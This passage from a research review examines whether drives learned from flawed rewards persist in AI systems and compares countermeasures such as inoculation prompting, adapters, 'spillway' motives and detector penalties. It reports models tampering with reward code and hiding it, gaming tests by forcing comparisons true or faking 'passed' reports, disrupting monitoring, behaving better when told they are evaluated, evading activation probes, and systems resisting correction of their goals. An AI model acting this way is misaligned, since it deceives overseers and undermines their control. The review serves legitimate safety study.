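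He is more hopeful about stopping updates selectively. On his account of compassion, the human brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present and stops updating this ability when they are absent. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when they could get away with it. This kind of persistence could therefore protect good drives as well as unwanted ones.

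Fear of spiders, another of his examples, shows how a tendency could persist even when it is often triggered. If just thinking of a spider causes a strong bodily reaction, the brain may treat that reaction as confirmation that spiders are dangerous. Thousands of harmless encounters may then fail to correct the fear.

### Systems that avoid correction

The agent in the workshop example avoids correction by accident. A system that understands its own training could avoid it on purpose, like people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Byrnes calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. It helps the developer if the system's goal it protects is good and does harm if that goal is bad. In *Reward Function Design*, he notes that people sometimes go further and change what they find rewarding, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram. An AI system with access to its own code might similarly change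 how fast it learns.

Byrnes expects systems with goals about the distant future to resist changes to those goals by default, since a system that no longer wants something is less likely to bring it about. He doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their own desires and regard them as growing wiser. His essay offers arguments and human analogies, not experiments on AI systems, so developers can't use it to predict how soon such resistance would appear.

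### From flattery to reward tampering

An early experiment on language models, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested whether correcting a mild form of cheating also removes a more serious one. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave the model a task they never trained it on, in which it could edit a version of its own training code to increase its reward.

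The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of those trials, it also hid the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials.

The researchers then trained the flattery away. This made the model tamper much less often, but still significantly more often than a model that had never gone through the curriculum. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered.

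Flattery and tampering must have had some shared cause inside the network, since correcting flattery also reduced tampering. But part of the tendency to tamper was separate, and it remained because the retraining gave the model no opportunity to tamper and be corrected. This is what we would expect from the learning rule, except that a correction can also affect behavior somewhat beyond the situations in which it occurs.

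The set-up was artificial because the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. The experiment is good evidence that retraining on the visible fault can leave a related one behind, but the rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Open models that learned to cheat

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom described a larger set of experiments at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They tested whether models that learn to cheat at programming also start to misbehave elsewhere, as Anthropic had found with its own models. They used four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion.

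The models trained on difficult programming problems where three hacks worked. A program could make every comparison return true, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". In one version, the prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model had previously trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing them.

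In the version with prompts, every model learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. The effect on other behaviour was much less consistent. The table gives results from two tests, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague and whether it would disrupt monitoring. The first three rows are among the worst runs with prompts, and the other four are all the runs with documents in which the model learned to hack.

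| Model | How it knew about the hacks | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% |

On two other tests, which used general questions, models from the same runs gave misaligned answers only 1.0 to 7.5 per cent of the time.

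As a baseline, the researchers trained models in the same way but disabled the hacks. With prompts, most of the models that could hack did worse than the baseline on the two tests in the table, although gpt-oss 120B was only minimally worse. With documents, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its baseline. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker despite its 65 per cent result, because its baseline also drifted towards misbehaviour. When the researchers accidentally combined prompts and documents, gpt-oss 120B misbehaved significantly less than its baseline. The documents alone increased misbehaviour in Olmo 32B and gpt-oss 120B, before any reinforcement learning.

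In most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested the model just after hacking peaked, so those results show what hacking teaches, not how long it lasts. In some longer runs, the reward collapsed to almost zero, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers don't know why. The hacks still worked throughout, so losing the habit temporarily didn't prevent the model from hacking once it rediscovered them.

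The habit may also have been shallow, since a model could memorise the only three hacks available. When a reader deleted the written reasoning of one of the released models, the model still hacked in all 20 attempts. A habit that doesn't depend on reasoning about reward would probably not stop just because the model learned that the reward had ended.

A fall in misbehaviour during tests also doesn't prove that the drive has faded, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. When the researchers told one of the hacking models that it was under evaluation, it misbehaved less, and this worked better than telling it to act ethically. The effect was small, and they tried it on only two models.

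### Deleting bad examples and replacing them

If removing the source of an unwanted behavior is not enough, the developer has to choose what to train on instead. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares removing bad examples with correcting them. Epifano fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and 605 harmless examples. Another model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 150 new tasks from 0 (no hacking) to 100.

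| Training data | Average hacking score | Answers scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 20.9 | 12% |
| All 605 demonstrations | 63.5 | 71% |
| 151 demonstrations deleted | 63.3 | 71% |
| 151 replaced with honest answers to the same tasks | about 42 | 39% |
| 151 deleted, and honest answers to 151 other tasks added | about 41 | 36% |

Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations made no difference, so the other 454 were evidently enough to teach the habit. Replacing that quarter with honest answers lowered the score by 21.0 points compared with deletion (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 34.0, three training runs per version). This narrowly missed the target Epifano had set in advance, a reduction of more than 21.3 points. Honest answers to different tasks of the same kinds worked about as well.

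Epifano made these changes before training, so they affected how strongly the habit formed. He tested repair after training on a different model, which had learned from bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers to 28.5 per cent of general questions. He continued its training for 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples:

- With corrected answers to the original medical questions, the rate fell to 2.4 per cent.
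- With correct answers to other medical questions, it fell to 2.5 per cent.
- With ordinary chat, it fell to 14.9 per cent.

Ordinary chat may have done less because the model already predicted it well, which left little for training to correct. The loss started at about 0.6 on ordinary chat and about 1.5 on correct medical answers. Epifano infers that the repair comes from examples the model gets wrong, as it does with the table of values.

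The speed of such repairs can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost instantly, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models into and out of misalignment repeatedly. Epifano matched the answer lengths in his chat examples and corrections, so length is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But he did not test whether the repair survives further training.

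### Tendencies that wait for a cue

A model that has been trained to stop misbehaving may also still misbehave in situations that resemble the original training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave generally, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. The rate was still only 0.41 per cent, so the later training had removed most of the tendency even in this setting.

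Mixing the good and bad examples in a single stage of training left much more misaligned behaviour than training in two stages. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but with the coding prompt it did so 25.0 per cent of the time. This is probably because a mixture keeps rewarding both kinds of behaviour and lets the model learn when each applies, whereas nothing rewards the bad behaviour in the second stage of two-stage training.

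The cue can be subtle. In another test, 20 per cent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

Developers can use this dependence on cues deliberately, as in inoculation prompting. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that hacked almost every time when the prompt described a loophole almost never hacked when it didn't.

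### A habit that spread through training data

The text that a model wrote under a reward's influence remains after the reward is removed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example through several of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. Users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as other users received.

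The reward for being nerdy unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many such answers in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. A habit can persist this way even if the developer trains a new network from scratch, because the new model learns it from the old one's writing.

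OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have affected it directly. This case is clear evidence that a habit can spread beyond the setting that rewarded it, but weaker evidence that the habit can survive without the reward.

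### What favours persistence and what favours fading

Most of these experiments measured habits, such as rewriting tests or giving bad advice. None first established that a model sought something for its own sake, then removed the reward that produced that drive and followed the model through long further training. Their results apply to drives only if drives respond to correction as habits do.

| Condition | Effect on the tendency | Basis |
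|---|---|---|
| Later training doesn't include the situations that bring it out | Persists, at least in part | Experiments on reward tampering and on insecure code |
| Training mixes good and bad behaviour, each with its own cue | Persists when the cue appears | Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues |
| The new reward is indifferent to it | Persists | Argument from the update rule |
| The model's old answers become training data | Can pass to later models | One real case at OpenAI |
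| The system foresees the correction and avoids it | Persists | Argument by Byrnes |
| The system keeps showing it and earns less by doing so | Fades, but can return if it starts to pay | Calculation for tables of values, and the experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* |
| Later training supplies correct answers in the same subject | Fades quickly | Experiment by Epifano, who did not test how long the repair lasts |
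| The bonus shrinks with experience, as some novelty bonuses do | Fades while training is still going on | Theory, and experiments with small agents |

A developer can test some of these conditions by counting how often the old behaviour appears during later training and checking whether it gets less reward than the alternatives. If it almost never appears, training has little opportunity to correct it, and the developer can't tell from the training record whether the tendency is gone or would reappear given the right cue.

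## Can training be arranged so that a flawed reward leaves no unwanted drive?

Later training doesn't reliably remove an unwanted tendency, so researchers have also looked for ways to stop it from forming. The method they have studied most is to ask the model, during training, for the behaviour the developer doesn't want. Two groups developed this method separately and published it in October 2025 under a shared name, *inoculation prompting*.

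### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it on programming problems. Each training example gave a problem, one test that the program had to pass, and a solution that cheated by returning exactly the answer this test expected. To inoculate a model against cheating, the developer

1. adds a sentence to every training prompt asking for code that passes the given test but fails on other inputs,
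2. trains the model on the same cheating solutions as before, and
3. leaves the sentence out when people use the model.

The researchers tried four versions of the added request on Qwen-2-7B base, a model not trained to follow instructions. Although every solution in the training data was a cheat, with two of the four versions the model solved more problems properly than it had before training. It could still learn correct Python and the form of a good answer from the cheating examples. Unrelated requests, such as one for lower-case letters, worked much worse, so the benefit does not come just from using different prompts in training and afterwards. Adding the request to data without any cheating did not significantly harm performance.

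### Less left to learn

The proposed explanation is that examples of cheating teach a model little if a request in the prompt already makes it cheat. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe such examples as less surprising to the model, so training on them puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general.

In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. It normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, still often in capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

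In another test, a smaller model first learned that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then protected the model against learning to speak Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. The same method worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals. The Bob result suggests that a prompt inoculates a model through the behavior the model already expects from that prompt.

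Wichers and colleagues put the idea into an equation. Let T\* be how often the training examples show the unwanted behaviour, and let T₀ be how often the untrained model shows it when the prompt asks for it. Training has to make up only the difference, and a fraction k of that change carries over to prompts without the request:

change in ordinary behaviour = k · (T\* − T₀)

Suppose every training example shows cheating, the untrained model never cheats unasked, and k is 0.8. If the request makes the untrained model cheat 90 per cent of the time, only 10 points are left to learn, and training raises cheating without the request to 8 per cent. If the request makes it cheat only 20 per cent of the time, 80 points are left to learn, and cheating without the request rises to 64 per cent.

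The same equation predicts that if the request also brings out a trait the developer wants, the model will learn less of that trait too. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training answers were empathetic and playful, and the prompt asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. When the training answers were playful and brief and the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned to be playful but not brief, as intended.

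### Choosing a prompt

If the explanation is right, developers can choose a prompt by checking which candidate makes the model misbehave most before training, rather than training on each one. Wichers and colleagues tested this in four settings. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the habit before training and how well the prompt inoculated against it.

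| What the data taught | Unwanted habit | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Returning the answer the visible test expects | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Rating a review highly because it mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Replying persuasively on Reddit | Insulting people | Qwen-2-7B base | 0.69 |

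Inoculation reduced the unwanted habit in all four settings while largely preserving the useful skill. The correlations include neutral and unrelated prompts, so they may partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts rather than between good and mediocre ones. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but worked far less well when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

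One result fits badly with the explanation that a prompt helps only by leaving the model less to learn. None of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B base cheat on the programming problems before training, yet they still inoculated it.

### Has the model learned to misbehave on cue?

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, offer another explanation. The model may have learned to misbehave, but only when it sees the training prompt, much as the models trained on insecure code misbehaved mainly under coding prompts. Tests without the training prompt would miss this.

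*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later found such cues by testing inoculated models with prompts that did not ask for bad behaviour. The behaviour returned when a prompt negated the training prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), copied its sentence structure, shared a keyword with it or mentioned the subject of the training data. A developer who tells a model not to be evil could set off the behaviour by accident.

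Dependence on cues doesn't explain everything, though. *Research note on selective inoculation* describes a control in which the added training prompt was a fact about bananas. This prompt also seemed to suppress the bad behaviour, but its effect weakened when the researchers switched to another neutral test prompt, while the effect of a relevant prompt persisted. They trained each version only once, on one combination of traits, so this is modest evidence that the prompt's content has an effect beyond providing a cue.

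Inoculation prompting has other limits:

- **The prompt has to produce the behaviour.** Riché and colleagues tried a cipher the model did not know, hate speech it refused to write, and a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods they compared in these cases.
- **The developer has to know what to ask for.** Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, points out that the method loses much of its value if complex traits need detailed prompts, because it is hard to predict exactly how a model will cheat.
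- **The model may become more obedient to bad requests.** This happened with two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked.

### Adapters and selective prompts

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they can attach and remove. They train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which contains both wanted and unwanted traits. Since the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The finished model keeps only the second adapter.

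In one experiment, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher, so the model never saw a plain French word. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. An inoculation prompt, by contrast, did not stop it from learning the cipher.

Across nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted ones than a prompt did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The results varied too much between set-ups to show how large the overall improvement is.

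Adapters also left fewer cues than inoculation prompts. In three set-ups where the prompts had created several, the researchers found none with the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, though it could easily miss one. The variants brought some of the cues back.

Another fix is to add the inoculation prompt only to the examples that need it. In the *Research note on selective inoculation*, half of the training examples showed a bad trait and all of them showed a good one. Inoculating only the bad half suppressed the bad trait as well as inoculating every example did. It also better preserved one good trait, writing in capitals, but made almost no difference to another, citing sources.

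Often nearly every training example contains the bad trait, so there is no clean half of the data. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used data in which only 5 per cent of examples were clean. They repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts, including some that negated the inoculation prompt. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. This reduced unprompted bad behaviour in all six of their set-ups and, on average, kept more of the good trait than ordinary inoculation did.

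Treating a bad example as clean clearly increased the bad behaviour, while inoculating a clean one had little effect, so developers should inoculate any example they are unsure about. The trained models still misbehaved when a prompt asked them to, so inoculation mainly narrows the range of prompts that trigger the bad behaviour.

### Does it work in reinforcement learning?

The two original papers tested only training on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that asks for cheating also leads the model to discover cheating sooner and do it more often. The results are mixed, partly because researchers have measured two different things.

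Some studies measured whether learning to cheat makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Riché and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced this spread by 75 to 90 per cent. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar benefit with Llama 3.3 70B. The model learned to cheat on programming problems with faulty tests, but with an inoculation prompt it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in the experiments at the UK AI Security Institute.

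Other studies measured whether the model still cheats at the task itself after the prompt is removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models cheated on 23 to 45 per cent of programming tasks, depending on the system prompt, while an uninoculated model cheated on 49.8 per cent under its training prompt. The models in *Countdown-Code* almost stopped cheating, but they had trained with a prompt about the specific loophole. A general request to cheat may therefore protect less than a specific one.

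### Teaching the message beforehand

A developer who can't control every later training prompt might try to teach the model an inoculation prompt's message in advance. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on roughly 56,000 artificial documents saying that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws, then let it learn to cheat without an inoculation prompt.

The documents seemed to work at first, since the model described reward hacking more favourably, defended this view in debates, and judged its own cheating more kindly. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

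In a second experiment, the documents said that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which means judging actions by their results. After this model learned to cheat, it did give more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that models learn from ordinary text. They used one model and one training environment, and more or better documents might have a stronger effect. Still, the developer could not have predicted the failure by asking the model what it believed.

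### A wish that developers can satisfy

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that some reward-seeking will survive whatever the developer does. It proposes giving the model a mild, harmless form of reward-seeking in advance, so that training strengthens this form instead of a more dangerous motive. The term "spillway" comes from the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

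The model should want a high score only on its current task, and it should believe what developers tell it about scoring. When the model is in use, developers truthfully tell it that it will get full marks whatever it does. Its desire for a high score then no longer favours any action, so its other motives determine what it does.

For example, suppose a model can't solve a problem honestly, and it values a full score at 2 and being honest with the user at 1. In training, cheating is worth 2 and admitting failure is worth 1, so the model cheats. If full marks are guaranteed, cheating is still worth 2, but admitting failure is worth 2 + 1 = 3, so the model admits failure. The guaranteed score adds the same amount to both options, so, like a potential-based bonus, it can't change which is better.

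This works only if the model still has good motives to fall back on, and if it cheats because it wants the score. A model that cheats out of habit would keep cheating.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports the first experiment. Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test, so a correct program always failed. The model could see the tests and pass them by writing the expected answers into its code.

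The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented assistant called PRISM-4 that has the spillway motive. They then gave it a *warm start* of 200 examples in which the assistant reasons about its unsatisfied wish and cheats. In the prompt, they told the model that the wish was unsatisfied during reinforcement learning and satisfied in the final test.

| Method | Cheating in the final test |
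|---|---|
| Spillway motive, with the warm start | About 10% |
| Spillway motive, without the warm start | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt describing the exact way to cheat | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway method an advantage, because the inoculated models had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The warm start also used the same kind of cheating that the model later learned. A developer who knew in advance how a model would cheat could often just detect and penalise the cheating. The specific inoculation prompt relies on the same knowledge.

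The warm start may have helped for the same reason that inoculation does. After the warm start, the model already cheated about 40 per cent of the time when its wish was unsatisfied and almost never when the wish was satisfied, so reinforcement learning had less to change. The researchers considered this explanation but found several runs that don't fit it.

It is also doubtful that the model acquired the intended motive. On easy problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks, it still cheated whenever the prompt described its wish as unsatisfied. This looks more like a habit triggered by a cue than a wish for a high score. The researchers attribute it to the warm start, in which an unsatisfied assistant always cheated.

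This training may also make the model think more about how developers score and select it, which could make scheming more likely. Redwood Research accepts that explaining the spillway's purpose to the model could have this effect, and that inoculation prompting raises the same concern. The experiment did not test for it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method, in which the developer tells the model how its answer to each training task will be judged. When the model is in use, the developer can describe stricter judging than would be practical in training, in the hope that the model will work to that standard. The only evidence for the method so far is two small experiments.

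### Penalising or discarding the cheating

All these methods let the model cheat in training and try to limit what it learns from cheating. The more obvious approach is to detect cheating and act on it. A December 2025 benchmark compared both approaches by having Qwen3-4B, a small model, solve programming problems in a setting where it could cheat by replacing the function that tested its programs. Without countermeasures, the trained model cheated 79 per cent of the time.

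The researchers compared *penalties*, which cancel the reward for answers that a detector flags, with *screening*, which leaves flagged answers out of training. They ran each version three times.

| Detector | With penalties | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe reading the model's activations | No run learned to cheat | One run learned to cheat |
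| Another language model as judge | Still gave some protection | Two runs learned to cheat |

Inoculation prompts gave only partial protection. Some runs ended with little cheating, and others with almost as much as without a prompt. The prompt that protected best also harmed the model's programming ability the most.

Screening was weaker than penalties because it removed cheating answers without discouraging the habits that lead to them. A model could still earn reward for a correct program that also replaced the test function, and that reward made real cheating more likely later. But when the detector made mistakes, penalties hurt the model's programming slightly more than screening did.

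A penalty also has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In this benchmark, a program earned 0.5 for its format and another 3 for passing the tests. If a detector catches 90 per cent of cheating and cancels the 3, cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that fails earns 0.5. If the model solves a problem with probability p, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p on average, ignoring false alarms. Cheating therefore still earns more on average than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 10 per cent of the time.

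*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, found that adding easier problems does reduce cheating. But it also weakened the case for penalties. With ten runs per version and twice as many training steps, the model learned to cheat in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or a judge.

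One likely reason is the data used to build the probe, which came from the same programming tasks in the first benchmark but from other tasks in the follow-up. When Wong and colleagues built a probe from cheating in the same environment, it suppressed cheating again. Here too, the protection was best when the developer already knew what the cheating would look like.

They also simulated detectors that made random mistakes. At 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, these did as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. A model can learn which cheating answers a real detector tends to miss, but it can't learn to exploit random mistakes. In two other environments, medical advice and biography writing, better-designed detectors improved on the simple ones, and some reduced cheating to its level before training.

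### Rewards that depend on the model's thoughts

The probe penalty is a simple example of a reward that depends on the model's internal activity as well as its behavior. Byrnes has argued for such rewards. A reward that responded to the intention to mislead could discourage even lies that nobody would discover, instead of just teaching the system not to get caught. He thinks human social instincts work partly this way, since people can feel guilty about things no one else knows about.

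The usual objection is that training against a reading of the model's thoughts may change the reading and not the thoughts. Wong and colleagues saw this happen when they penalized a model using a probe. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already tended to miss. Later its activations changed too, making the probe a less reliable indicator of what the model was doing. This happened even though the model received only an ordinary penalty and wasn't trained directly on the probe's internal calculations.

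These experiments used a small language model and a simple probe, while Byrnes writes about brain-like systems, so they don't rule out a better version of his idea. However, with the probe built from the same environment, cheating stayed low in new training runs while the activations still shifted about as much as they had under the ordinary probe. A developer who checked only for cheating would have concluded that the penalty was working and missed that the probe was becoming less reliable.
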